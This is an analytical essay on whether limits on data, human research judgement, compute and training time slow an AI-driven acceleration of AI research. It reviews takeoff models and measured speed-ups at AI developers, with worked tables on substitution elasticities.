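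The supply of tasks cannot grow 3.5-fold a year for long if each task takes a fixed amount of expert time. At an assumed $100 an hour, $2 billion buys the work of about 10,000 full-time experts. Five more years of that growth would require about five million experts, at roughly $1 trillion a year. After that, the supply could grow only about as fast as the expert workforce.

The amount of data depends less on expert hours than this calculation assumes, because a model can attempt the same task thousands of times and learn from its mistakes. Extra attempts require more compute but no more expert time. They bring diminishing returns once the model has mastered the task, though, so experts have to keep supplying different tasks.

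Models could supply some of that variety themselves. In programming, for example, a model can write a problem and the tests that a correct solution must pass, and a computer can run those tests. Cunningham and colleagues think this kind of data may be easier to expand than web text, and that AI could help design future environments. Millidge notes that people already build environments with AI assistance. This shows that an expert's hour can produce more tasks than before, but it doesn't show how far a model can improve on tasks it writes itself. More tasks will not mean more useful data if the tasks are too similar or their tests are faulty.

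Millidge also concludes that if developers have to put this much human effort into covering every skill with examples, their models still lack the general ability to learn that people have, and that covering all human knowledge this way would be slow and extremely expensive.

### Data from AI systems and their use

AI-generated data is cheap, and it can transfer ability from one model to another efficiently. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small 2019 model that kept 97% of the capabilities of the larger model it learned from, with about 3% of the training compute. But a student that mainly imitates its teacher does not advance the frontier. Advancing it requires data with information the teacher lacked, such as the result of running a program. Quality is also a concern. Chang, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Generative AI Meets Data Quality*, model an economy in which firms can replace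 real-world data with much cheaper AI-generated data, but make more errors in production as a result.

Production is another source of new information. In *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026), producing anything also yields data about how to do it. Each task has its own stock of data, and machines get better at the task as that stock grows. Machines take over a task when they become cheaper than people, so the data workers generate helps machines replace them.

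In the model, poor substitution between tasks promotes automation. When tasks are complements, a task that machines do badly becomes a bottleneck, so the economy devotes more resources to it, which generates data where it is scarce. In the long run, machines in the model take over every task.

However, the long run may take a very long time to arrive. With a fixed number of machines, the share of tasks left to people falls only as a power of time. If it fell as 1/t, for example, it would be 10% after ten years, 5% after twenty and 2.5% after forty. Machines would take over a smaller fraction of the remaining tasks each year, so automation would be too slow to escape the ceiling in Aghion and colleagues' model. Farboodi and colleagues find explosive growth only when the economy also reinvests its output in more machines.

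In the model, automation can also become lopsided. Data from one task may help with similar tasks, so a closely connected group of tasks can improve rapidly on its own data while little of that data reaches the rest of the economy. The model is theoretical and assumes that work leaves usable records that never lose their value. Much real work leaves no such records, and companies may not share the ones they have. Both problems would slow the spread of automation further.

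### When only checkable abilities accelerate

A shortage of data may limit some abilities much more than others. Computers can check mathematical proofs and test programs, so developers can use compute to generate training data in these fields. Business strategies and choices of research direction are much harder to grade, and good examples of either are scarce.

Cunningham and colleagues capture this by splitting AI capability in two. *Narrow* capability is the ability to improve algorithms, and *broad* capability is what raises economic output. Only narrow capability feeds back into algorithmic progress. Broad capability benefits from better algorithms, but nothing in the loop depends on it:

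```
algorithms → narrow capability → better algorithms
algorithms → broad capability → economic output
```

Algorithmic efficiency accelerates if the total strength of its feedback loops is above one. For broad capability to accelerate as well, a stricter condition must hold:

```
total strength of the loops + change in passthrough > 1
```

The *passthrough* is the percentage rise in broad capability from a 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency. The second term, which Cunningham and colleagues call a superelasticity, is the percentage change in the passthrough from the same 1% rise. It is negative if each further 1% rise in efficiency raises capability by less than the one before.

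Suppose the loops have a strength of 1.2, and broad capability depends on algorithmic efficiency and a fixed stock of data, with equal shares and a σ of 0.5. The passthrough is then 0.5, and each 1% rise in efficiency reduces the passthrough by 0.5%. Algorithms improve faster and faster because the loop strength is above 1, but the growth of broad capability slows down because the sum, 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.7, is below 1. As data becomes scarcer, the −0.5 term approaches −1, and broad capability approaches a level ceiling.

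Cunningham and colleagues' best guess is that the second term is close to zero, because scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen steadily with the logarithm of training compute. But benchmarks tend to cover abilities that are easy to check, so the index could keep rising steadily while harder-to-measure abilities fell behind. The line between the two kinds of ability is also blurred, since checkable work includes much of software and mathematics, which are valuable in their own right.

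A narrow acceleration could eventually remove the data shortage. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a system that only optimises algorithms might discover one that learns from far fewer examples or keeps learning while people use it. Broad abilities could then catch up quickly. But some subjects may still offer too few examples. Kasy argues that reliable genetic prediction can require more genomes than there are living people, and that macroeconomists have only one observation of the United States after the 2008 financial crisis.

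## Do human work and elapsed time set the pace?

AI research also includes work that is hard to check, such as judging which ideas are worth testing, and people still do much of it. These tasks become the limiting input as AI speeds up the others. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, including one week of steps that AI can't do. If AI does everything else ten times faster, the project takes 1.9 weeks and the human steps take up 53% of that time. With a hundredfold speedup, the human steps take up 92%.

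### When AI can do nine tenths of a project

Suppose a laboratory has ten researchers, and every project has ten steps that each take one researcher a week. Each researcher handles a different step, as on an assembly line. A project takes ten weeks, and the laboratory finishes one a week.

Now AI makes nine of the steps instantaneous. A project takes one week, ten times faster than before, and can't get any faster until AI can do the last step too. But the laboratory still finishes only one project a week, because the researcher who does the last step was already busy full-time. The other nine researchers have nothing to do. If they can learn the last step, all ten can work on separate projects, and the laboratory finishes ten a week.

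This example allows no substitution between steps, which would raise the ceilings. The table shows the most that research output could rise if AI did 90% of the tasks at no cost:

| σ between tasks | People stay at their old tasks | People move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no gain | 10 times |
| 0.5 | 10 times | 100 times |
| 0.61 | 37 times | 370 times |

The last row uses Tadepalli's value of σ, and the left-hand figure in the row above is the ceiling given by Amdahl's law. Moving people raises the ceiling tenfold in every row because it puts ten times as many of them on the tasks that limit output.

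A real laboratory would probably fall between the two columns. If the last step is choosing research directions, nine programmers who have lost their old jobs may be little help to the one person who was good at it.

### What people still do

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (Favaro and Wright, 2026) is the most detailed record of how this work is divided, and the source of the 378 categories of research task mentioned earlier. Chan and colleagues cite its main result, that the share of research and development AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

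Two figures five months apart are a poor basis for a forecast. If the human share keeps falling by a quarter every five months, people will still do about 37% of the work in August 2027. If automation instead follows an S-shaped logistic curve through the same two points, people will do only 10% by January 2027. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd that falls between these, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of 2027.

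The total also doesn't show which tasks remain. Epoch AI has published its own list of more than sixty research tasks and rated how far current AI automates each, from 0 to 5, but it drew the list from a literature review and brainstorming, not from records of work. In an earlier Anthropic survey, most employees said they could fully delegate no more than 20% of their work. Engineers tended to hand over tasks that were boring, low-stakes or easy to check.

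Favaro and Clark (2026) tested research judgement more directly for Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. They took 129 moments from working sessions when a researcher chose a direction that was unproductive for a while. They showed AI models the session up to that point and asked them what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice. Anthropic's best model won 51% of these comparisons in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

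The researchers had chosen badly at all 129 moments, so the test favours the models. At another 127 moments, where the researchers had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If every decision belonged to one of these two groups, more than two thirds of the researchers' decisions would have to be bad for the best model to beat them overall. The rise from 51% to 64% is better evidence than either figure alone, because the moments and the method stayed the same. AI could already be useful as a second opinion, if researchers can tell when to take its advice.

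Models do far better when people have defined success for them. In an experiment that Favaro and Clark describe, Claude agents worked on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute. The agents proposed and designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

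METR's November results show a similar divide. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the time horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and now doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would reach 500 hours, or about three months of full-time work, in early 2028.

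The growth rate of METR's time horizons seems fairly reliable. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but at the current pace an error of that size would shift the date at which models reach a given horizon by only about four months. Differences between kinds of task matter much more. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

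For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch AI tried six recent models on tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. No model met that standard on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch AI's benchmark index. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and struggled to pick out the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a problem for any plan to have AI check AI.

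Epoch AI's work differs from AI development, and its standard is demanding. A model that does 82% of a job well may still save an employee most of a day. But the evidence consistently shows that models fall much further short in choosing problems and recognising good work than in carrying out experiments.

Favaro and Clark expect this gap to matter less than it seems. They argue that breakthroughs such as the Transformer arrive years apart, and that in between, researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks and fix it. They estimate that setting direction is a single-digit percentage of the work, so people who did nothing else could each steer far more research than today. At 5%, Amdahl's law would allow a twentyfold speed-up. However, the share of time a task takes is a poor measure of how well people can do more of it. A researcher who now chooses one direction a month may make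 worse choices if they have to choose twenty. Anthropic's employees already have far more new ideas and projects than the company can pursue.

AI may also learn to choose which research ideas to pursue. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that models can sometimes predict better than experts which ideas will work. If models can eventually do the same for larger decisions, the human tasks will be a temporary bottleneck, as they were at every earlier stage of automation.

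### More code, but how much more progress?

Companies report widely varying speed-ups, partly because they measure different things. Anthropic counts the lines of code its engineers add to its products and systems. It also asked 130 research employees how much more they produced with its Mythos Preview model than they would have without AI. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and estimated how much faster the company's models were improving on benchmarks.

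Two other studies from 2026 cover programmers more generally. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, by He and colleagues, followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered a doubling of output with AI. Demirer, Musolff and Yang compared coding activity with the software that developers released. MIT Sloan describes their work in *AI boosts worker productivity*.

| What the researchers measured | Increase |
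|---|---|
| Code per engineer per day at Anthropic, 2024 to mid-2026 | 8 times |
| Anthropic research staff's own estimate of their output, March 2026 | 4 times |
| Pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer at one firm | 2 times |
| Speed of Anthropic's progress on benchmarks since October 2025 | 1.9 times |
| Coding activity, Demirer and colleagues | up to 2.8 times |
| Software releases, Demirer and colleagues | 1.3 times |

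The last two rows show most clearly that more code does not bring proportionately more finished work. At the top of the range, each release involves more than twice as much coding as before. Downloads did not rise in proportion either. The firm that doubled its pull requests saw no rise in the share it later reversed, so the extra changes were not obviously worse, though a change can go unreversed and still matter little to anyone.

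Anthropic says its eightfold figure for code output almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa of METR has tried to estimate researchers' real speedup from it. A commenter on his analysis considers an engineer who spends half their time coding and whose every change needs a fixed amount of other work, such as planning and review. Even if coding took no time, this engineer could only double the amount of code, because the other work on twice as many changes would fill all their time. An eightfold rise requires that coding used to take at least seven eighths of the time, that AI now does much of the other work too, or that engineers now put less thought into each line. Review is already a bottleneck at Anthropic, where people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it. Claude now reviews every change as well, and in a test on past incidents it would have caught about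 a third of the bugs that caused them.

Self-reports also have problems. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic staff survey and found that it provided little evidence about risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR's previous research had also shown that people struggle to judge how much AI speeds them up. Anthropic expects that the true gain in March was somewhat below fourfold.

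Cunningham and colleagues calculate that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raised research productivity by at least 15%. From the speed-ups that engineers report, they estimate that each point has raised it by about 9% since the launch of coding agents, and that this effect is growing. If engineers overestimate their gains, the true figure is lower.

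METR's estimate doesn't depend on what employees believe. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 around the estimate of 1.9. Other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. The benchmarks mostly contain well-specified tasks, so the acceleration could be smaller for the kind of work Epoch AI graded.

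Speeding up researchers also may not speed up progress equally, because experiments still need compute. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that people would have to work about five times faster to double the overall pace of progress. He puts the figure at about eight in the AI Futures Project's model, and thinks a statement by Anthropic implies about forty. METR's doubling is therefore roughly what Greenblatt would expect if the employees' own estimate were nearly right, but far more than the figure implied by Anthropic's statement would predict.

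AI may not account for all of the doubling. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more compute. Counting that compute separately reduces AI's share to less than half.

The automation figures support the same conclusion. If AI did 26% of the research tasks and gave no help with the rest, research could run at most 1.35 times as fast with a σ of 0.5 and nobody moving from the automated tasks to the remaining ones, or 2.2 times as fast with a σ of 0.61 and everybody moving. A doubling of progress would be close to the top of that range, so part of it probably came from extra compute or from AI's help with tasks that people still lead.

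*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from continuing over the next year. This is important evidence against an imminent ceiling from human work, but outsiders can't examine it because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks and most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

### Waiting for the next model

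Elapsed time would still matter even if AI could do every research task. Nobody can add months to a year, so if progress needed a fixed amount of time, time would be the slowest-growing input.

The clearest example is training runs, which can take three months or more according to Chan and colleagues. A better algorithm may help with the next experiment immediately, but it makes the AI systems doing the research more capable only after the developer has trained a new model with it.

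A simple calculation shows how much this could slow progress. Suppose algorithmic efficiency triples in a year at today's research speed, and research speed doubles whenever a finished model incorporates another tripling, even after allowing for ideas getting harder to find. Suppose also that the developer trains one model after another, each using the algorithms known when its training began.

| Length of each training run | Months until research is 10 times faster | Months until it is 100 times faster |
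|---|---|---|
| no delay | 16 | 17 |
| 1 month | 20 | 23 |
| 3 months | 27 | 33 |
| 6 months | 36 | 42 |

Three-month training runs delay the tenfold speed-up by 11 months. Going from a tenfold to a hundredfold speed-up then takes six months instead of under two. Retraining therefore slows the later part of takeoff most, when everything except the training run has become fast. Each run adds to what Ord calls the loop's generation time.

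However, the length of a run is partly a choice. By the earlier estimate, the largest known data centre could finish a run the size of most 2026 Claude models in about four days. Better algorithms can also shorten runs. If efficiency has risen a hundredfold, a developer can train a model as good as the old one in one day instead of three months. It can also keep the three-month run and train a more capable model, or do some of both by training for nine days with the equivalent of ten times the compute.

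Long training runs make less sense when algorithms improve faster. Chan and colleagues describe a scenario in which AI progress becomes ten times faster within about 1.5 years, if no other bottlenecks emerge. Efficiency would then double roughly every two weeks. By the end of a three-month run, the newest algorithms would be about a hundred times as efficient as those it started with. A developer who waited a month could then train the same model in about three weeks, finishing after seven weeks instead of thirteen.

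A developer can't use the same gains both to shorten a training run and to make the model more capable. Adding chips also shortens a run only up to a point, because each training step builds on the one before. Reinforcement learning on long tasks could be particularly slow. If a model needs a day to attempt a task and has to learn from each round of attempts before starting the next, thirty rounds take a month, however many attempts run in parallel.

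Developers can also improve a model without retraining it from scratch, by training it further or giving it better tools. OpenAI got 18 months of gains from a single base model, which suggests that full retraining need not set the pace for quite a long time. But a new architecture usually requires full retraining, and, as Chan and colleagues note, nobody knows how far developers can improve a model without it or how much efficiency gains can shorten training runs.

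### Experiments that depend on one another

Faster thinking shortens only part of a research project. Suppose a project needs twelve experiments, run one after another because each result determines what to try next. Each experiment takes a week to run, and people need another week to interpret the result and prepare the next one, so the project takes 24 weeks. AI researchers who think 50 times faster would finish in just over 12 weeks, and even infinitely fast ones would need 12 weeks because the experiments would take as long to run.

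A laboratory can reduce the waiting by starting the next experiment before the last one finishes. If each result could lead to any of five follow-ups, the laboratory can run all five alongside the first experiment. This halves the number of rounds, but takes six experiments instead of two. Running three stages at once takes 31 experiments instead of three. The compute needed grows quickly with each added stage, and compute may itself be scarce.

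AI researchers could avoid some of this cost by running only the follow-up they think most likely, finding smaller experiments that answer the same question, or stopping a failing run after a day. With fast AI researchers, a laboratory that could get the same information from one-day experiments would finish the twelve in less than two weeks. How much these methods help depends mostly on whether small, short experiments predict what happens in large models. The same uncertainty makes it hard to tell how scarce compute is.

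Many growth models leave out this limit. In Whitfill and Wu's equation, for example, adding enough researchers could make research arbitrarily fast if σ is one or more. Chan and colleagues object that some problems must be solved in sequence and that hardware speed is limited. They also point out that such models have been checked against growth of a few per cent a year, far below the rates in an intelligence explosion.

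How long it takes to get a result varies by field. Anthropic regularly asks its models to make the training code of a small AI model run faster, a task with quick, automatic feedback. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4 times. The gains depend on how inefficient the starting code is, but they show how quickly AI can improve where each attempt takes minutes. A frontier training run takes weeks or months, and a study of a drug's long-term effects can take decades. Elapsed time is therefore a weak constraint on much of today's algorithmic research, a stronger one on ideas that only work at full scale, and probably the strongest on abilities that AI can learn only from slow events in the world.

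## How much longer is takeoff in quantitative models?

Suppose an AI company suddenly has a thousand times as much cognitive labour but no more chips, and it wants to make three years' worth of algorithmic progress. If labour and compute start with equal weights in a CES function, the time it needs depends heavily on ρ:

| ρ | σ | Speed of progress | Time for three years of progress | Shortest possible time, with unlimited labour |
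|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 32 times | 1.1 months | no minimum |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 10 times | 3.5 months | 1.1 months |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 5 times | 7.4 months | 6.4 months |

This stretch of takeoff lasts about three times as long at a ρ of −0.2 as at 0, and more than six times as long at −0.4. In the last row the company is close to its ceiling, so another thousandfold rise in labour would save it only about a month. Davidson's preferred range for ρ, −0.2 to 0, covers the first two rows.

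The calculation assumes that ideas don't get harder to find, that labour stays constant after the initial jump, and that new algorithms take effect immediately. Published models drop some of these assumptions, and several also let the supply of chips grow. Few papers report how their results change with σ, but readers can usually make a rough estimate from the formulas.

### Takeoff with partial automation

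Davidson's 2023 framework was one of the first formal models of AI takeoff. It models spending on chips, hardware research and software progress, and includes the period when people still do much of the work. Davidson's median estimate was that going from AI that can automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can automate all of them would take about three years.

The framework combines tasks with a σ of 0.67. The next table shows how much research could speed up if AI labour were unlimited and people moved to the tasks AI could not do. It uses Tadepalli's formula for the limit set by human tasks.

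| Share of tasks AI can do | Highest speed-up if σ is 0.5 | Highest speed-up if σ is 0.67 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.6 times | 2 times |
| 50% | 4 times | 8 times |
| 90% | 100 times | 1,000 times |
| 100% | no limit | no limit |

At the start of takeoff, even unlimited AI labour could only about double the speed of research. A lower σ weakens the acceleration most in the middle of takeoff, and the limit disappears when AI can do the last task. Poor substitution between tasks therefore lengthens takeoff and concentrates the acceleration near its end. How long takeoff lasts depends mainly on how quickly AI learns the remaining tasks, which Davidson had to estimate before useful coding agents existed.

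### A software explosion with fixed compute

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Tom Houlden, starts at full automation. In its scenario, a company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, which gives it 900 times as much cognitive labour. Compute stays constant, and AI labour grows in proportion to the quality of the software.

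Three uncertain quantities drive the results:

| Quantity | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 to 32 times | 8 times |
| Return to software research | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.2 |
| Possible improvement before software reaches its limits | a million to 10¹⁶ times | – |

Progress accelerates after the initial jump if the return is above one, and the return falls as software approaches its limits. When Davidson and Houlden drew the three quantities at random, about 60% of the simulations compressed more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about 20% compressed more than ten years into the same period.

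These are years of *total* AI progress at recent rates. Forethought attributes half of that progress to growing compute, so software alone has to improve by as much as it usually does in six years, which is twice as demanding as the opening example. With equal starting weights and a ρ of −0.4, even unlimited labour could not achieve this in a year, because research could run at most 5.7 times as fast and would need almost 13 months.

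The model combines labour and compute in Cobb-Douglas form, which sets σ to one. Forethought calls this an important assumption, and replacing it with a CES function confirms its importance. The next table keeps the median return, gives labour and compute equal starting shares, and places no limit on software. Returns to research effort are set so that a σ of one gives the median eightfold speed-up.

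| ρ | Initial speed-up | Time for a thousandfold improvement in software |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 times | 3 months |
| −0.2 | 4 times | 13 months |
| −0.4 | 2.6 times | 27 months |

If software kept doubling in quality every three months, the pace the model assumes for recent years, a thousandfold improvement would take 30 months. With a ρ of −0.2, the fully automated company takes four times as long as in the Cobb-Douglas case, and a ρ of −0.4 removes almost all the benefit of automation. The gap is wider than in the opening table because labour's share keeps falling while ideas keep getting harder to find.

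However, the published result already makes some allowance for scarce compute. The lowest initial speed-up in the range is only twofold, and Davidson and Houlden adjusted the return to research for compute bottlenecks. They also drew on interviews for *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project. The researchers interviewed guessed that they would be only 40% slower with a tenth of their compute, whereas equal shares and a σ of one imply that they would be 68% slower. If the researchers are right, compute matters less than equal shares imply, and all the times in the table are too long. But people who have always had plenty of compute may find it hard to judge how they would work with much less.

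Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill also used the Cobb-Douglas form in 2025, and came to a much less explosive conclusion. They estimated the return to research by comparing the growth of algorithmic efficiency with the growth of OpenAI's inputs:

```
growth of research inputs = 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 = 1.15
return to research = 1.1 / 1.15 = 0.96
```

Compute grew by 1.3 log points a year, staff by 0.85 and efficiency by 1.1. The weights, about two thirds for compute and one third for labour, come from a guess about each input's share of research spending. When AI automates research and compute stays fixed, only the labour input grows, so the return that matters for an explosion is about 0.32.

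The same correction divides every estimate of the return by three, so in this framework an explosion with fixed compute needs an uncorrected return above three. Ho and Whitfill's other estimates, which used the number of published papers as the research input, had central values above one for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, but all of these fall below one after the correction.

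Two analyses with the same σ can therefore reach different conclusions about whether progress accelerates. They differ in the weight they give compute and in how much they allow for AI systems becoming smarter, as Davidson and Houlden do, as well as more numerous. The correction starts as a division by three and grows over time if σ is below one, because labour's share keeps falling. If σ is above one, labour's share rises and the correction gradually disappears. Tadepalli's simulations, where just under half the draws end in an explosion, have no such correction because they leave out experimental compute.

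### Forecasts based on measured speed-ups

The AI Futures Project forecasts dates for AI milestones. One is the *automated coder*, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Another is the *superhuman AI researcher*, which a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

The original version of its model used METR's time horizons to decide how much effective compute an automated coder would need. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises this choice. One parameter describes whether each doubling of the time horizon gets easier, and changing it can move the automated coder's predicted arrival from 2028 to 2049. The note proposes more direct measures, such as how much AI speeds people up.

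Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, describe a version of the model that can do so. They subtract one from the speed-up that AI gives to coding and extrapolate the doubling of the result until it reaches the level of an automated coder. The AI Futures Project also changed the model to include the training needed before software improvements take effect. This made very fast takeoffs less likely, as we would expect from the earlier calculation about waiting for the next model.

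Three months later, the group's timelines became much shorter. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) combine METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed with METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. This implies that AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast, a level that comes five months later in the *AI 2027* scenario. They all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down, and they give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. That would require the last part of takeoff to take less than a year.

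The forecast depends on how much of the acceleration AI caused. If AI accounts for less than half of it, as Tadepalli's analysis of research compute suggests, the speed-up due to AI is less than 1.45 times rather than 1.7 times.

Even an accurate measurement of today's speed-up wouldn't determine what happens with far more labour. Greenblatt puts the increase in researchers' speed needed to double overall progress at about eightfold in the AI Futures Project's model. In a simple CES function, that figure fits at least two very different cases:

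| Case | 8 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 1, labour's starting share is one third | 2 times | 10 times | no limit |
| σ = 0.59, labour's starting share is one half | 2 times | 2.7 times | 2.7 times |

Takeoff keeps accelerating as AI labour grows in the first case, but in the second, progress has almost reached its maximum by the time labour has grown a thousandfold. Anyone extrapolating a measured speed-up has to assume that the second case is wrong or that AI will relieve the bottleneck another way, such as by choosing better experiments. METR's report of no obvious bottleneck over the next year supports the near-term forecast, but it can't show what would happen at a thousand times today's labour.

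### Has AI started to accelerate itself?

Cunningham and colleagues avoid choosing a σ by asking how strong the feedback is now. They multiply three quantities:

```
return to research
× rise in research effort from one more point on the ECI
× rise in the ECI when algorithmic efficiency grows
> 1
```

They set the first quantity to one, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. The third is about 6.5 ECI points per log point of efficiency, or about 4.5 points per doubling. The product exceeds one if each additional ECI point raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. One point is roughly the difference between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8.

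The 9% estimate starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 alongside Anthropic's coding agent. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A 9% gain per point compounds to about a fourfold increase over 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's figure is too high, so they conclude that progress hasn't been sustaining its own acceleration.

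This conclusion is less secure than the gap between 9% and 15% makes it look. The 9% is an average over more than a year, during which the effect was probably growing. If the effect rose steadily from zero, it would now be about 17%, above the threshold. If the true increase in productivity was only twofold, the same reasoning gives a current value of about 9%.

The threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate, which includes the later stages of training, that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. With that figure and the same growth in research inputs, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to 7%. But research inputs have probably been growing faster since companies began using large numbers of coding agents, which would raise the threshold again.

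Research spending offers another way to check how close a company is to the 15% threshold. Cunningham and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, one more ECI point raises research effort by the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers, multiplied by a factor of 0.15 to 0.3. To reach the threshold, a company would then have to spend at least half of its research budget on running AI researchers, and all of it if the lower factor is right. Nobody outside the companies knows the current share, but the companies could easily show how close they are by publishing it.

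In this approach, σ determines how long an acceleration could last. If AI labour and experimental compute are complements, a company could pass the threshold and later fall below it. Slower growth in compute would add a separate delay. In the forecast for compute slowdowns, for example, AI reaches a one-month time horizon four years later than it otherwise would.

### From research to the whole economy

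Economy-wide models estimate when AI will make people much richer, which requires progress in far more than software. Epoch AI's GATE model links AI development to economic growth. Investment pays for chips and better algorithms, more effective compute lets AI do a larger share of tasks, and the extra output pays for more investment. The model's elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.61.

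Jones and Tonetti use a σ of 0.3, the same value as in their study of past automation. They derive a simple formula for what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at part of today's work while everything else stayed the same:

```
output afterwards / output before = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))
```

Here s is these tasks' share of the economy. Software makes up about 2% of American output, so with a σ of 0.5, infinitely productive software would make the country only about 2% richer. Workers receive about two thirds of output, and Jones and Tonetti assume for illustration that half of that pays for cognitive work. The next table applies the formula to this third of the economy and to a much larger share, using their σ and GATE's central, lowest and highest values.

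| σ | All cognitive work (one third of the economy) | 95% of the economy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.17 (GATE, low) | 1.1 times | 1.8 times |
| 0.3 (Jones and Tonetti) | 1.2 times | 3.6 times |
| 0.5 | 1.5 times | 20 times |
| 0.61 (GATE, central) | 1.9 times | about 110 times |
| 0.83 (GATE, high) | 7 times | about 2 million times |

Unlimited cognitive ability would raise output by less than a fifth with a σ of 0.3, and would nearly double it with GATE's central value. The models differ much more when machines can do almost everything, because small differences in σ then have enormous effects. The formula understates the gains if people who did cognitive work can move to the remaining tasks, but even the doubling would be small compared with the increase in AI capability needed to produce it.

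### Why one simulated economy explodes and the other does not

Jones and Tonetti also simulate growth over time. In their model, new ideas make machines better, firms give machines more tasks, output rises, and some of the extra output pays for research. They run the model with two sets of parameters. In the first, machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, as in American private business since 1950. In the second, the whole economy has the computer industry's gap of 9.5 points.

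| March 2026 version | AI continues past automation | The whole economy behaves like the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of income per person at the start | 2% a year | 4.2% a year |
| Later growth | 2.5% by 2075 | over 6% by 2030, almost 10% by 2040 |
| Income compared with the old trend | 13% higher in 2060 | 2.4 times as high in 2040 |
| Eventual outcome | very high but finite growth | infinite income shortly before 2060 |

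The eventual outcome depends on a number called Φ (phi, but unrelated to the φ in the research equation), which measures the total strength of the feedback from ideas through output to further ideas. Growth explodes if Φ is above one. It is approximately

```
Φ = (growth of people's productivity + automation rate/(1 − σ)) / growth of total output
```

The automation rate is the percentage of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. People's productivity at a given task grows by an assumed 0.5% a year, and total output by 3%. An automation rate of 1.7% gives a Φ of about 1 (0.95 in the first simulation), and a rate of 4% gives about 2 (2.06 exactly).

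With a Φ of 0.95, income growth would eventually approach 19% a year, even though the simulation assumes population growth of only 1%. It gets there extremely slowly because the economy starts far from that path and each additional idea speeds up the next one only a little. The 2.5% in 2075 therefore comes early in a long acceleration. With a Φ of 2.06, the feedback is much stronger, but automating the last important tasks still takes about 40 years.

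The formula contains σ, so it also shows how much the result depends on poor substitution. The next table varies only σ.

| σ | Φ if AI continues past automation | Φ if the economy behaves like the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 0.3 | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| 0.61 | 1.6 | 3.6 |

The first simulation is almost exactly at the boundary of explosive growth. A σ above about 0.32 would make it explosive, and the GATE value would put it well past that threshold. The fast simulation stays explosive even with a σ of 0.1.

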